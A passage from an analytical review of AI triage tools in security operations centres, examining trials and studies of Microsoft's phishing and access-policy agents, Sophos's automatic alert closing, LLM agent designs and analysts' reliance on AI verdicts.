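Bono argues for closing the harmless verdicts without review because analysts agree with them so often that showing them does little good. But participants still caught 54% of the wrong ones. Without review, the average number of missed attacks rises from 0.94 to 1.48 per queue, while the number of false alarms falls by about 2.7. Leaving time aside, closing the verdicts is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about five times as bad as a false alarm. The trial used a ratio of four, so a slightly higher one would have reversed the result.

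Bono replies that reviewing these emails takes a lot of time and attention, and the figures support this. Reviewing the 20 emails with harmless verdicts took about 37 minutes and caught 0.54 attacks, or about one attack every 70 minutes. Reviewing the five emails labeled malicious caught about one attack every four minutes. At the lower attack rate in the original sample, an analyst would have to review harmless verdicts for about two hours to catch one attack.

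Whether that is too much depends on what else the analyst would do with the time. An hour or two to find a real phishing email is not obviously worse than the 75 minutes that Kohgadai's respondents reported for one thorough investigation, usually of a harmless alert. But for a team that already leaves alerts unopened, saving about 37 minutes on every 25 reported emails is substantial.

Bono also concludes that the agent's productivity gains imply "no protection costs". One of the paper's opening questions is whether recall stays close to the manual baseline, for example within three percentage points. When emails the agent judged harmless were closed without an analyst seeing them and the agent's recall was 80%, the analysts' overall recall was 70%, against 79% in the unaided group (or 82% if calculated from the unaided rates in the behavior table). After adjusting for participants' experience,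 Bono estimates the loss at four points (*p* = 0.497). A loss of that size could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a loss of about 15 points, so the trial does not show that recall stayed within three points of the baseline.

When analysts see only the emails the agent labels malicious, overall recall is the agent's recall multiplied by the share of its correct malicious verdicts that analysts confirm, or 0.80 × 0.88 ≈ 0.70. The agent would need a recall of about 90% to match the unaided group's 79%. On the original emails, where the agent made no errors, analysts and the agent together reached 88%, better than analysts working alone.

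A team could also have analysts judge only a random sample of the emails with harmless verdicts, without seeing the verdicts, to estimate the agent's miss rate. The unaided group caught 83% of the attacks in question, against 54% in the informed group, although it also raised more false alarms. Elastic, a security software company, takes a different approach in its alert-triage product. Automatic closing is off until the customer turns it on, and then applies only to alerts that the AI classifies as false alarms with a confidence above a threshold the customer sets.

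A lack of review also affects how the agent learns. Analysts can correct Microsoft's agent in plain language, and it can apply those corrections to similar emails later. But analysts are much more likely to correct verdicts they see, so the corrections will mostly concern harmless emails labeled malicious. Over time, that could teach the agent to close more emails without teaching it which attacks it has missed. According to Ndichu and colleagues, there is still no standard, auditable way to tune a tool using analysts' decisions without the tool gradually coming to suppress too much or developing blind spots that an attacker can control.

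### Automatic closing beyond phishing

The trial covers only reported emails, but Microsoft's product documentation describes a preview version of the same agent that also handles some identity and cloud alerts. These include attempts to guess passwords across many accounts and signs that a server has opened a connection for an intruder. The agent also resolves these alerts if it classifies them as false alarms. The trial doesn't show how often those classifications would be wrong.

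Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, report that a machine-learning system handled about 3.1 million alerts over six months for a SOC at the security company Sophos. It automatically closed 61%, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%. The system learns from analysts' past decisions and tries to predict whether an analyst would have opened an investigation. This suits it to repetitive alerts, but it may learn to close alerts about the kinds of attack that analysts habitually overlook.

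AI agents built on a general-purpose model did much worse in a simulation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. All five used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and could search the surrounding logs before deciding. Even the best design dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Because most alerts were harmless, about 92% of its dismissals were still correct, a figure inferred from its published scores.

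One reason may be that most agent designs treated an empty search result as a sign that the alert was harmless, even though they might have searched in the wrong place. Four of the five dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when none of their searches found anything. The Phishing Triage Agent's explanations can invite the same inference. In a sample that Bono reproduces, the agent justifies a harmless verdict partly by saying that the analysis found no evidence of phishing. A reviewer would need to know what the agent had examined to judge how strongly this supports the verdict.

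Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. The third requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. The miss rate fell to 3.1%, while the share of alerts sent to analysts rose to 18.4%, from 8.5% to 14.0% in the earlier designs. The test used a single simulated attack scenario, and nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. Still, it suggests that a system that closes alerts without human review could miss far fewer attacks if it required stronger evidence before closing them.

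### Limits of the trial

The planted errors may have been easier to catch than real ones. The agent had originally classified every one of these attacks correctly, so they were probably more recognizable than emails it would misclassify. If real errors are also harder for people to catch, reviewers would catch fewer than 54% of them, which would strengthen the case for closing emails judged harmless without human review. On the other hand, a real explanation for a wrong verdict may contain a mistake that reveals the error. Bono removed that clue by making sure the fake explanations didn't obviously conflict with the emails.

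Bono also excluded 13 people who scored below 40%, reasoning that this was well below what guessing would achieve. Four were in the unaided group, three in the informed group and six in the third. Bono says the exclusions do not change the qualitative results. They could still affect the exact rates, because each group had fewer than 60 people and the most important comparison rests on one email per person.

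The table of times lists the informed group's averages as 2.8 seconds per malicious email, 1.8 seconds per harmless email, and 50.5 seconds per email for the full set, which can't all be right. Five malicious emails at 2.8 and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 add up to 50, so the first two figures make sense as minutes per email and the third as minutes per queue. The calculations above treat them that way. The percentage differences are the same in either unit.

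Microsoft sells the product it tested, and its marketing has overstated the results. Pinkston (2025), in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, announced the agent's general release, claiming it "Identified 6.5X more malicious alerts". In the trial, the 6.5-fold increase was in attacks found per minute of analyst time, calculated for an agent that makes no errors and closes harmless emails before analysts see them. For an agent with 80% precision and recall, the figure was 3.1 at the trial's 20% attack rate. Bono attributes 83% of the gain in both cases to the shorter queue and the rest to the verdicts and explanations. The total number of attacks caught did not increase in the trial, as both groups found about 4.1 of the five when they reviewed everything.

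### Explanations and first impressions

The informed participants were using the agent for the first time and saw an explanation beside every verdict. Two smaller studies suggest that both the style of explanation and experience with the tool affect how people respond.

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested four styles of explanation on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Participants classified 65% of alerts correctly when the tool showed only its confidence, 71% with a short written explanation like those of Microsoft's agent, 78% when the tool showed what would have changed its recommendation, and 82% with a confidence bar and an optional written explanation. Novices sometimes accepted the written explanations uncritically. Rajhans did not test people without advice or report how often participants followed wrong advice,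 so the study can't show whether any of these explanations would have reduced the 46% in Microsoft's trial.

Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, studied how trust develops over a sequence of alerts. Participants, not all of them professional analysts, worked in a simulated SOC with an AI triage tool that gave some deliberately misleading recommendations. Those who saw several correct recommendations early often began accepting them almost automatically. Those who saw a misleading one early tended to keep checking and overruling the tool, even after it improved. Assertive wording also made people more likely to accept a recommendation.

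The text of the study gives no sample size or acceptance rates, so its results can't be compared with the 46% and 17%. The design is also unclear, because Malamas and Koutras say that all participants saw the same alerts in the same order and that the tool behaved the same way for everyone, yet they compare people who met errors early with people who did not. The two groups may have differed in whether they noticed an early error. If so, more skeptical people could have been both quicker to notice it and more inclined to overrule the tool later.

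Microsoft's trial can't settle the question either, because every informed participant saw the email wrongly judged malicious among the first five and the one wrongly judged harmless among the remaining 20. The 2026 paper *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposes another experiment on how analysts use a tool's confidence signals, with 25 graduate-level students and 15 practitioners, but leaves it to future work for lack of resources and ethics approval.

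## Triage recommendations from Microsoft's guided response and later AI agents

Bono planted errors in the phishing trial and could therefore count how many of them analysts accepted. Most published figures on triage tools come from everyday use or from tests on old incidents, where nobody plants errors and a recommendation usually counts as correct if it matches an earlier analyst's decision.

*AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes one such tool, guided response, in unusual detail. The tool has advised users of Microsoft's Defender security software since April 2024. It works on incidents, which are groups of alerts that Defender has linked, for example because they involve the same file or internet address.

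### How guided response works

Guided response can suggest a verdict on an incident and an action to contain it, and can list up to five similar past incidents. The possible verdicts are true positive, false positive and benign positive. Microsoft treats a benign positive as informational, and the category resembles the benign triggers that analysts described to Alahmadi and colleagues.

Every week, Microsoft trains two models in each region on records of what customers' analysts did. One predicts the verdict, and the other predicts the action, which can be to contain a user account, isolate a machine or stop a virtual machine. Both are random forests that combine the votes of 100 to 400 decision trees. Their inputs include each alert's severity, the detector that raised it and the organization that received it, so the models can learn how a particular SOC usually responds.

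The models score new incidents every 15 minutes. Customers see a recommendation only if the model's confidence is above a threshold, which Microsoft sets so that about 90% of recommendations should be correct.

The software searches the same organization's records from the past 180 days for similar incidents. It looks first for incidents that came from exactly the same detectors and have the verdict it is suggesting. It adds incidents with other verdicts only if it finds fewer than five. Microsoft's security experts judged 94% of a sample of these matches relevant, but the matches are a poor check on the verdict because the search favors incidents that share it. An analyst who doubts the suggestion and looks at the similar incidents will mostly see cases that agree with it, even if colleagues have often judged such incidents differently.

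### What the accuracy figures measure

Freitas and Gharib report 87% precision and 41% recall for the verdict model, and 99% precision and 62% recall for the action model. These "recall" figures measure coverage, the share of cases in which the model is confident enough to make a recommendation, so about 59% of incidents get no suggested verdict. When the researchers tested the verdict model on past incidents and required a verdict for every one, its recall was 86%.

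That 86% is an average over the three verdicts, and the model did somewhat worse on real attacks. For one region, Freitas and Gharib break down the results for 9,160 incidents. Analysts had judged 1,149 of these to be true positives, and the model labeled 220 of them benign or false. Freitas and Gharib call this kind of error rare and put it at 2.4%, but the figure depends on the denominator:

| The 220 missed true positives as a share of | Share |
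|---|---|
| All incidents (9,160) | 2.4% |
| Incidents that the model called benign or false (8,103) | 2.7% |
| Incidents that analysts had judged true positives (1,149) | 19% |

The 2.7% figure is useful to an analyst deciding whether to trust a "harmless" verdict, and the 19% figure to a manager who wants to know how many attacks the model would dismiss. Both should be lower for the verdicts customers see, because the test included incidents on which the model had little confidence.

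All of these figures measure agreement with earlier analysts. If an analyst closed a real attack as a false positive, the test marks the model correct for giving the same label and wrong for identifying the attack. Such mistakes may not be rare, since unaided analysts in the phishing trial missed about one attack in six. Analysts also use the labels inconsistently. About 81% of the model's errors involved the benign-positive category, which has no standard definition.

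The test may also have been easier than real use. Freitas and Gharib split past incidents into training and test sets with the same mix of verdicts, and they don't mention separating them by date. Turcotte and colleagues warn that mixing dates inflates a security model's score by letting it learn from attacks that came after those it is tested on.

Microsoft trained and tested the action model only on alerts for which an analyst had taken one of the three actions. The 99% precision therefore shows that the model usually picks the same action as the analyst when some action was needed, which in practice is mostly a choice between an account and a machine. The test doesn't measure how often the model would recommend isolating a machine that should have been left alone. Freitas and Gharib acknowledge that analysts take no action on most alerts and that their data do not fully capture a SOC's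 experience.

### What customers did with the recommendations

Freitas and Gharib also report an 89% positive response rate from users, "based on the confirmation or dismissal of recommendations". They do not say how many users responded, to which kinds of recommendation, or what share of recommendations drew any response. The figure presumably excludes analysts who ignored a recommendation or followed it without clicking to confirm. Confirming a recommendation also does not prove that the analyst carried it out.

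Even if 89% were a true acceptance rate, it would not measure how often analysts accept wrong recommendations. If 90% of recommendations are right, as Microsoft intends, analysts could accept 89% of the total while accepting either none or all of the wrong ones.

Microsoft released the paper with a dataset, GUIDE, which covers about a million incidents at 6,100 organizations over two weeks. It contains analysts' verdicts and, for 26,000 alerts, the containment actions they took. Other researchers can use it to build and test triage models, but not to calculate how often analysts followed guided response, because it has no field for what guided response recommended.

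Microsoft has since begun recommending the order in which analysts should work, using a system that ranks a SOC's open incidents by urgency (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026, *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*). Users kept the ranking in 97.4% of 354,403 sessions, but it is the default, and users who keep it can still open incidents in any order. Freitas and colleagues treat the figure as evidence that customers have adopted the ranking, not that it makes them more productive.

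The ranking seems to be good advice. Security researchers reviewed the queues of 1,000 customers without seeing the system's scores and chose the incidents that most needed attention. On average, 9.3 of the system's top ten were also in the researchers' top ten, compared with 5.2 when the queue was sorted by severity. Customers were less sure about the scores. In a survey of 17, all said that the reasons displayed with a score helped them understand it, but only ten said without qualification that the scores reflected priority, while six said they partly did and one said they did not.

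*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared how long analysts took to resolve incidents at 89 organizations that had started using Microsoft's Copilot, which includes advice on how to respond to incidents, and at 88 similar organizations that had not. It covered about 95,500 incidents that analysts resolved within 12 hours. Resolution times did not clearly change in the first two months. From the third month, they were about 30% shorter at the organizations with Copilot, relative to the comparison group. Given the standard error, the true reduction could be anywhere from almost zero to about 50%.

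Bono and colleagues caution that the organizations chose to adopt Copilot and may have hired more analysts or bought other software at the same time. Their data also do not show whether analysts resolved incidents correctly. Shorter resolution times could mean that Copilot helped analysts reach the right answer sooner, or that analysts approved its suggestions without reading them.

### Closing alerts by predicting what analysts would do

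Guided response is retrained weekly, so when an analyst accepts a wrong verdict, the next model is trained to treat that verdict as correct and may repeat the mistake. Freitas and Gharib describe no step that excludes verdicts analysts gave after seeing a recommendation.

Turcotte and colleagues took precautions against this in AACT, the Sophos system that automatically closed 61% of alerts over six months. For each new alert, AACT calculates how often analysts investigated alerts of the same kind over the past day, week and month, both for that customer and across all customers. It makes similar calculations for the users and machines involved, and checks when the same kind of alert last appeared. It uses these results to estimate the probability that an analyst would investigate the alert, and closes the alert if the probability is below a threshold.

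Sophos excludes automatically closed alerts from the training data. It also sends analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed, drawn from every kind of alert so that rare kinds are represented. The sample provides new training examples, and the 1.36% miss rate comes from it.

The method is much better than testing on old decisions alone, because it checks closures that nobody would otherwise see. But it still measures disagreement with analysts, so it will probably miss attacks that they habitually overlook. Sophos's interface also shows AACT's threat score beside an alert, and Turcotte and colleagues do not say whether they hid the score from the analysts who judged the sample. In the phishing trial, analysts were much more likely to miss an attack when they saw a wrong "harmless" verdict, so a visible low score could make the measured miss rate lower than the true rate.

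A small miss rate can still mean many missed alerts. In the six months of data that Turcotte and colleagues used to evaluate AACT, analysts investigated about 13% of alerts. If the same was true of the 3.1 million alerts in the live deployment, a 1.36% miss rate would mean roughly 5,700 wrongly closed alerts. Turcotte and colleagues put the number at less than one a week per customer.

Most of these mistakes did little harm, because one attack usually sets off several alerts. In all but two cases, the same event produced another alert that AACT handled correctly. The researchers traced both exceptions to alerts that analysts had mislabeled. AACT updates its counts within five minutes, so a wrong label can affect the next similar alert before anyone has time to correct it.

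Turcotte and colleagues also tested AACT on simulated attacks, where they knew which alerts came from attacks without relying on analysts' judgments. AACT missed 9% of the attack alerts while removing about 95% of all alerts from the queue. The test assumed that analysts correctly labeled every alert within 16 minutes, which favored AACT. It also used a different threshold from the one Sophos uses in practice, so the 9% isn't a corrected version of the 1.36%.

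### AI agents that investigate alerts themselves

An AI agent built on a language model can search the logs and judge the evidence itself, so it doesn't need a history of analysts' decisions. That could keep it from repeating analysts' oversights, but its searches can fail in other ways. Tsegai and colleagues tested five agent designs with GPT-4.1 and reported results for each. Their alerts came from the same collection of simulated attacks that Turcotte and colleagues used.

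| Design | How the agent reaches a verdict | Attacks missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticizes and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each in light of the last | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Investigates three times and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) |
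| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 158 (70.2%) |

The counts for Self-Refine and ReAct are calculated from the study's published rates. The simplest design did best, although it escalated far too few alerts. Its scores imply that it raised one false alarm among the 1,022 harmless alerts and missed 91 attacks.

The agents were much more likely to dismiss an attack when their searches returned no records. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attacks when it found no records and 30.3% when it found some, compared with 80.0% and 27.6% for Direct-Prompt. None of the designs included a check on whether the agent had searched thoroughly enough.

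The agents' habit of dismissing alerts when they find no records is easy to overlook in a SOC where most alerts are harmless. Across all five designs, investigations that found nothing led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 wrong ones. An operator who accepted all of these dismissals would have been right 82% of the time but would have missed every attack among them. The five designs made another 391 wrong dismissals after finding at least some records, for a total of 602.

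Agents became less accurate when asked to review their own verdicts. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, 79 of which had been right, and Chain-of-Verification changed 157, 132 of which had been right. In 74 of Self-Refine's changes, the agent had retrieved no new records and only reinterpreted what it already had. On this evidence, operators have no reason to trust a recommendation more because the same agent has double-checked it.

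Tsegai and colleagues' revised system, in which separate agents propose, challenge and decide, missed seven of the 225 attacks. It caught 84 more attacks than Direct-Prompt and raised about 11 more false alarms. Four of its seven misses were among the five alerts for the two rarest kinds of attack in the sample, service scanning and an intruder's attempt to gain administrator rights, but five alerts are too few for a reliable rate.

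The first agent's instructions may have done more to reduce the misses than the separate challenge and decision. They describe dismissal as the higher-stakes decision and state that finding no related events is not evidence that an alert is harmless. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first agent working alone and the complete system each caught 50. Adding the other agents reduced false alarms from five to one but used more than five times as much text processing.

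Tsegai and colleagues refined these instructions on 170 other alerts from the same simulated attack, which may have given their system an advantage over the five standard designs. The system still performed well in a second simulation with different attacks, missing one of 20 attack alerts. On five openly available models, it caught between 9% and 100% of the attacks, but only 64% of escalations were correct with the model that caught them all. GPT-4.1 was about 18 months old when the study appeared, so current models may do better even with the standard designs.

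*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on investigations recorded in working SOCs and also found that several cooperating agents did better than one. It reports a "false-positive rate" of 29.8% for a single agent without search tools, 24.9% for a single agent with them, and 14.2% for the group of agents. This rate is calculated on verdicts that an alert needs no action, where an error would normally count as a miss. Read literally, the definition means that the best system was wrong about roughly one in seven of the alerts it dismissed. Four of the seven authors work for the company Fluency Security.

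### A study of 148 analysts working with an AI agent

Neither set of experiments on AI agents tested what analysts do with the agents' verdicts. *Beyond the Hype* (2025), by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, compares analysts who worked with and without Dropzone AI, a commercial agent that investigates alerts. According to Dropzone AI's *AI in the SOC*, the study involved 148 analysts and two investigation scenarios. Dropzone AI reports that analysts who had the agent's help were 22–29% more accurate and 45–61% faster.

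Dropzone AI, which sells the product, describes the study as independent, but the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced it as a joint report from both organizations. The vendor's involvement doesn't make the results wrong, but whoever chooses the scenarios largely determines how often the agent will be right.

Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) quotes the report's statement that it focused on escalated alerts "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding". The headline gains do not show whether the agent gave any wrong advice, or how many analysts would have followed it. If the agent reached the right conclusion in both scenarios, analysts who accepted its findings without reading them would have looked just as accurate as those who checked them, and faster. If it was sometimes wrong, the accuracy gain combines the benefit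 of its good advice with the harm from its bad advice.

The study also covered only two scenarios. Its 148 participants allow a fairly precise estimate of how much the agent helped in those two investigations, but two cases are weak evidence about the range of alerts that a SOC receives. A third scenario, in which the agent confidently reached a wrong conclusion, would have allowed the researchers to measure directly how often participants accepted wrong advice.

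## What analysts asked a chatbot in a working operations center

The tools described so far give analysts verdicts automatically, but a chatbot responds only when asked, so its logs show which parts of a decision analysts chose to hand over. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyzed ten months of these logs from eSentire, a company that monitors other organizations' networks for attacks. Analysts asked for a direct verdict in about 4% of queries, and the researchers concluded that analysts had kept the decision for themselves.

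### How the researchers collected and sorted the queries

Between May 2023 and March 2024, 45 eSentire analysts sent 3,122 queries to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They had volunteered after seeing an announcement on the company's messaging system and knew that eSentire would log their queries anonymously. They used GPT-4 through a web page separate from their security tools. The model could not search the internet or eSentire's systems, and company policy banned giving it confidential data.

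The researchers removed 32 queries that GPT-4 could not meaningfully answer, which left 3,090. Three of them then labeled each query by its task, subject and phrasing. To check consistency, all three separately labeled the same 310 queries. Their agreement was 0.79 for task, 0.82 for subject and 0.90 for phrasing on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers read GPT-4's answers to understand what the analyst wanted, but did not systematically classify the answers or assess their accuracy.

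### Explaining commands and editing text

| Task | Queries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining, analyzing or writing commands | 948 | 31% |
| Writing and editing text | 676 | 22% |
| Working with code, scripts and search patterns | 341 | 11% |
| Everything else | 1,125 | 36% |

A command here is a typed instruction to a computer, often one that had appeared in an alert. Analysts typically pasted it in and asked what it did. The text queries were mostly requests to correct grammar or reword an incident description. The remaining queries covered many smaller tasks, such as identifying an unfamiliar file, and 156 were greetings, thanks and other conversation.

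Usage varied widely among analysts. One of the 45 analysts sent about 600 queries, while 34 were light users, some of whom sent fewer than five. The most common tasks were the same when the researchers left out the ten heaviest users. Use grew from fewer than ten queries a day in the summer of 2023 to more than 30 in early 2024, and the number of active analysts rose from four in the first month to 25 at the peak.

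Thirteen analysts stopped using the chatbot within two months. Nine of them had shown no sign of frustration, but one stopped after two wrong answers in a row and another after GPT-4 refused a request. Two other analysts also received apparently wrong answers but kept using the chatbot for months. The study describes these cases individually and gives no overall count of wrong answers.

### Did analysts keep the decision for themselves?

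The 4% figure covers roughly 120 queries, such as "is it malicious" or "is this a threat". Among queries about commands, the share was 3%, all from seven analysts. CSIRO, the Australian national science agency, ran the study with eSentire and announced that GPT-4 had helped with routine tasks "while leaving judgement calls to the human expert" (CSIRO, 2025).

Analysts asked GPT-4 for few verdicts. They may have wanted to decide for themselves, but there are other possible reasons. GPT-4 had no information about the customer's network, so it often couldn't distinguish an attacker's command from an administrator's. The ban on confidential data also limited what analysts could share with it. Some may have been reluctant to ask for a verdict because they knew their employer was logging their questions.

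Analysts may have been more willing to ask for an assessment when they could give the model everything relevant. Of the 61 queries about email security, 13 asked for a threat assessment of an email rule, an instruction to forward or delete certain messages automatically. An analyst can paste in the whole rule, and GPT-4 can often judge it without knowing much about the network.

An explanation can also determine whether an analyst escalates an alert, even if the analyst didn't ask for a verdict. Suppose an alert reports that a laptop ran a command creating a scheduled task called "Updater", which runs a hidden script whenever the user logs in. The analyst asks GPT-4 what the command does. GPT-4 might answer that the command sets up a regular check for software updates, or that it keeps a program running after a restart, as attackers often do. Both answers fit the command, and only the contents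 of the script would show which is right. The analyst will probably close the alert after the first answer and escalate it after the second. Either way, the researchers would label the query as a request to understand a command and leave it out of the 4%.

According to Singh and colleagues, GPT-4's answers about commands often identified suspicious behavior, and many also described risks and suggested next steps. These answers were recommendations, even if the analyst had asked only what the command did. For this reason, Rajhans calls explanation in security tools "a decision-shaping mechanism." *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), a study of non-experts doing phishing and intrusion detection, notes that people accept an AI system's suggestions more readily when it seems confident, whether or not it is right.

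The logs rarely show what analysts did with an answer. The researchers labeled only 38 queries, about 1%, as ones in which the analyst reacted to an earlier answer, such as by confirming it or saying they could not verify it. This figure doesn't measure how often analysts checked answers, because they could have used another tool or asked a colleague.

Microsoft's phishing trial measured how often analysts accepted wrong verdicts, but the eSentire study has no equivalent figure for wrong explanations. CSIRO plans a follow-up to compare two years of logs with analysts' own accounts. This could show how much checking analysts believe they do, but measuring the errors they accept would still require knowing the outcome of each alert.

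### What practitioners say they check

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026, all of whom had used language models. Most said that a person should verify a model's output before it takes effect, and one engineer said that experienced colleagues cross-checked it by hand. A few admitted that they didn't always verify it. The true number may be higher, since the researchers warn that participants may have overstated how carefully they check.

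The participants also rated five risks of using language models, including made-up output and data leaks. They rated over-reliance highest in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. One SOC manager expected people to skip a review because the model had been working well, then skip it again, until the model was making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing, though the manager had not seen this happen.

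Several of the errors practitioners report occur because the model lacks information about the local environment. The same manager's model kept flagging nightly backups as possible data theft because it had no information that large encrypted transfers at night were normal there. Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees had described the same problem with older detectors. In other cases, the model fabricated information. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 892 posts about language models in security forums on Reddit. One poster had made up a malware name, and the model described the malware as though it existed.

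Someone caught all of these errors. A practitioner who accepted a wrong answer and never found out could not report it, so interviews and forum posts probably overrepresent obvious mistakes.

Checking also takes time. In ten of the Reddit posts, people complained about the work of verifying or correcting a model's output. One person said their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents. A team in that position has a strong incentive to stop using the tool or to stop checking its output.

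Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed did not want to delegate core security decisions such as detecting attacks and analyzing incidents. They disagreed about automatic responses. One analyst considered them too risky, while another thought a slow response was worse because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day.

People mostly report using these tools in ways that fit this caution. Among the Reddit posts describing tools already in use, 28% mentioned writing scripts and queries, 26% reports and documentation, and 18% triage or incident response. Only five posts in the whole collection described handing routine tasks entirely to a model.

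There are exceptions. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees told Thurner and colleagues that it already used a language model to triage impossible-travel alerts. Nath and colleagues quote a post by someone whose team had a model assess its noisy, low-impact alerts and pass only the outliers to a person. Nobody would normally review the other alerts, as with the emails that Microsoft's phishing agent closes.

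Two researchers saw some of this checking during six months of fieldwork in a multinational company's SOC. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes building language-model tools with the analysts there. The first version of one tool couldn't read the alert, so it wrote log searches containing generic or invented values. Analysts disliked it and used it more only after the researchers let them supply logs and added examples from their own work. Analysts generally treated the tools' output as provisional and considered whether it was consistent and easy to inspect.

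One new recruit described using a tool that drafts an explanation of what caused an incident: "I start my investigation with this to get an approach for the investigation". Someone who works this way may check every detail of the draft and still not consider other causes.

### An AI agent tested on eight real tickets

In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou measured how such a tool affected speed. They built an AI agent for a university SOC where students do the Tier 1 work. The agent reads a ticket, searches logs and outside databases, and drafts a report with a verdict, evidence and recommended actions. Two of the researchers, who had been working there as entry-level analysts, handled each of eight real tickets once by hand and once with the agent, alternating which method came first.

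| Average time per ticket | By hand | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Four tickets done by hand first | 15.9 minutes | 6.9 minutes |
| Four tickets done with the agent first | 10.4 minutes | 10.0 minutes |

The researchers report that the agent cut the time by about 40% on average, which matches the average for the seven tickets on which it was faster. Across all eight, total time fell by 36%. The order made a large difference, because whoever handled a ticket for the second time already knew what was in it. On first attempts alone, tickets took an average of 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 minutes with the agent, a 37% reduction, although this compares different tickets.

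The sample is tiny, and the people using the agent had built it, so ordinary analysts might save less. The researchers also give no accuracy rate for either method.

The paper describes one wrong verdict in detail. An alert reported a possible attack on a web server's database. The agent judged it malicious, citing the alert and the sender's poor reputation, and recommended isolating the server. A reviewer asked the agent to look at the actual traffic. The agent then found only a request for an image whose file name contained the word "Reverse", which is also a database function, and changed its verdict to a likely false alarm.

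The reviewer caught this error by asking for evidence. A request like that in the eSentire logs would also fall outside the 4%, so the other 96% could include queries that helped analysts reject a wrong conclusion as well as queries that led them to one.

### What a study of GPT-4 can show about 2026

The eSentire logs end in March 2024, and that study's chatbot could do much less than the university's agent. An analyst had to find the suspicious command, paste it in and work out what the answer meant for the alert. Newer systems do most of this themselves. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026) describes a system that writes and runs log searches, then helps the analyst choose an outcome for the incident, justify it and decide how to fix the problem. Analysts who use such a system may never ask "is this malicious?", because a suggested answer comes with the ticket, so the 4% figure is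 little evidence of how much they rely on AI for verdicts.

The practitioners' accounts are also becoming dated. The Reddit posts run from December 2022 to September 2025, and many of the complaints in the interviews are about general-purpose chatbots without access to the organization's data. Thurner and colleagues expect problems such as disorganized data to outlast the limitations of particular models. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but analysts won't necessarily catch a larger share of those that remain.

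A field study from September 2026 suggests that analysts' habits may be changing. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports that analysts "overwhelmingly" used an AI companion's results in the reports they wrote to close tickets, if the results were easy to verify. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time per ticket, compared with their own estimates of how long the work took by hand. The researchers conclude that verifiability is the key to adoption, but analysts may also feel safe copying easy-to-verify output without checking it.

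## AI advice on access policies, tested with identity administrators

A mistake in an access policy affects every sign-in the policy covers until someone corrects it, whereas a wrong verdict on a phishing email affects only one message. Microsoft has tested an AI agent that advises the administrators who write these policies. They did better with the agent than without it, but the trial did not measure how often they followed wrong advice. Studies of access reviews, in which managers confirm or remove their staff's permissions, provide some evidence on that question.

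### How an access policy goes wrong

A conditional access policy is a rule about who may sign in to a system, from where, and with what proof of identity. For example, a company might require members of its finance group to enter a code from their phone when they sign in to the payroll system from outside the office. If a new payroll clerk isn't in the finance group, the rule doesn't apply to them, and anyone who steals the clerk's password can sign in from anywhere. A rule can also cover too many people. If the company extends this one to all staff before they have registered their phones, it will lock many of them out, possibly including the administrators who could fix it.

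According to Microsoft's documentation, its Conditional Access Optimization Agent checks an organization's access policies every 24 hours by default. It flags policies with too many exceptions, which can leave gaps, and policies with none, which can cause a lockout. It changes an existing policy only after an administrator approves the suggestion. It can create new policies without approval, but only in report-only mode, which records what a policy would have done without enforcing it.

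Report-only mode reveals lockouts better than it reveals gaps in coverage. It logs the sign-ins that a new policy would have blocked, so an administrator can see if the policy covers too many people. If it covers too few, nothing unusual appears in the log, and the administrator has to think to look for sign-ins that the policy should have covered.

### Four tasks for 162 administrators

Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, tested the agent on 162 identity administrators from the freelance marketplace Upwork. About 80% reported more than three years' experience. The researchers randomly assigned 79 to a group that could see the agent's suggestions and 83 to a group that could not. Both groups could use web searches and other AI tools, so the trial measures what the agent added to those tools.

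Participants examined a simulated small organization in Microsoft's administration software. They could read its settings but not change them, and they entered their answers in a survey. Each of the four tasks was worth up to one point.

| Task | Scoring | Unaided average | Aided average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge two similar policies | Half a point for each policy correctly identified | 0.44 | 0.60 |
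| Find missing baseline policies | F1 score | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Plan the gradual rollout of a new policy | Grade from a language model | 0.72 | 0.85 |
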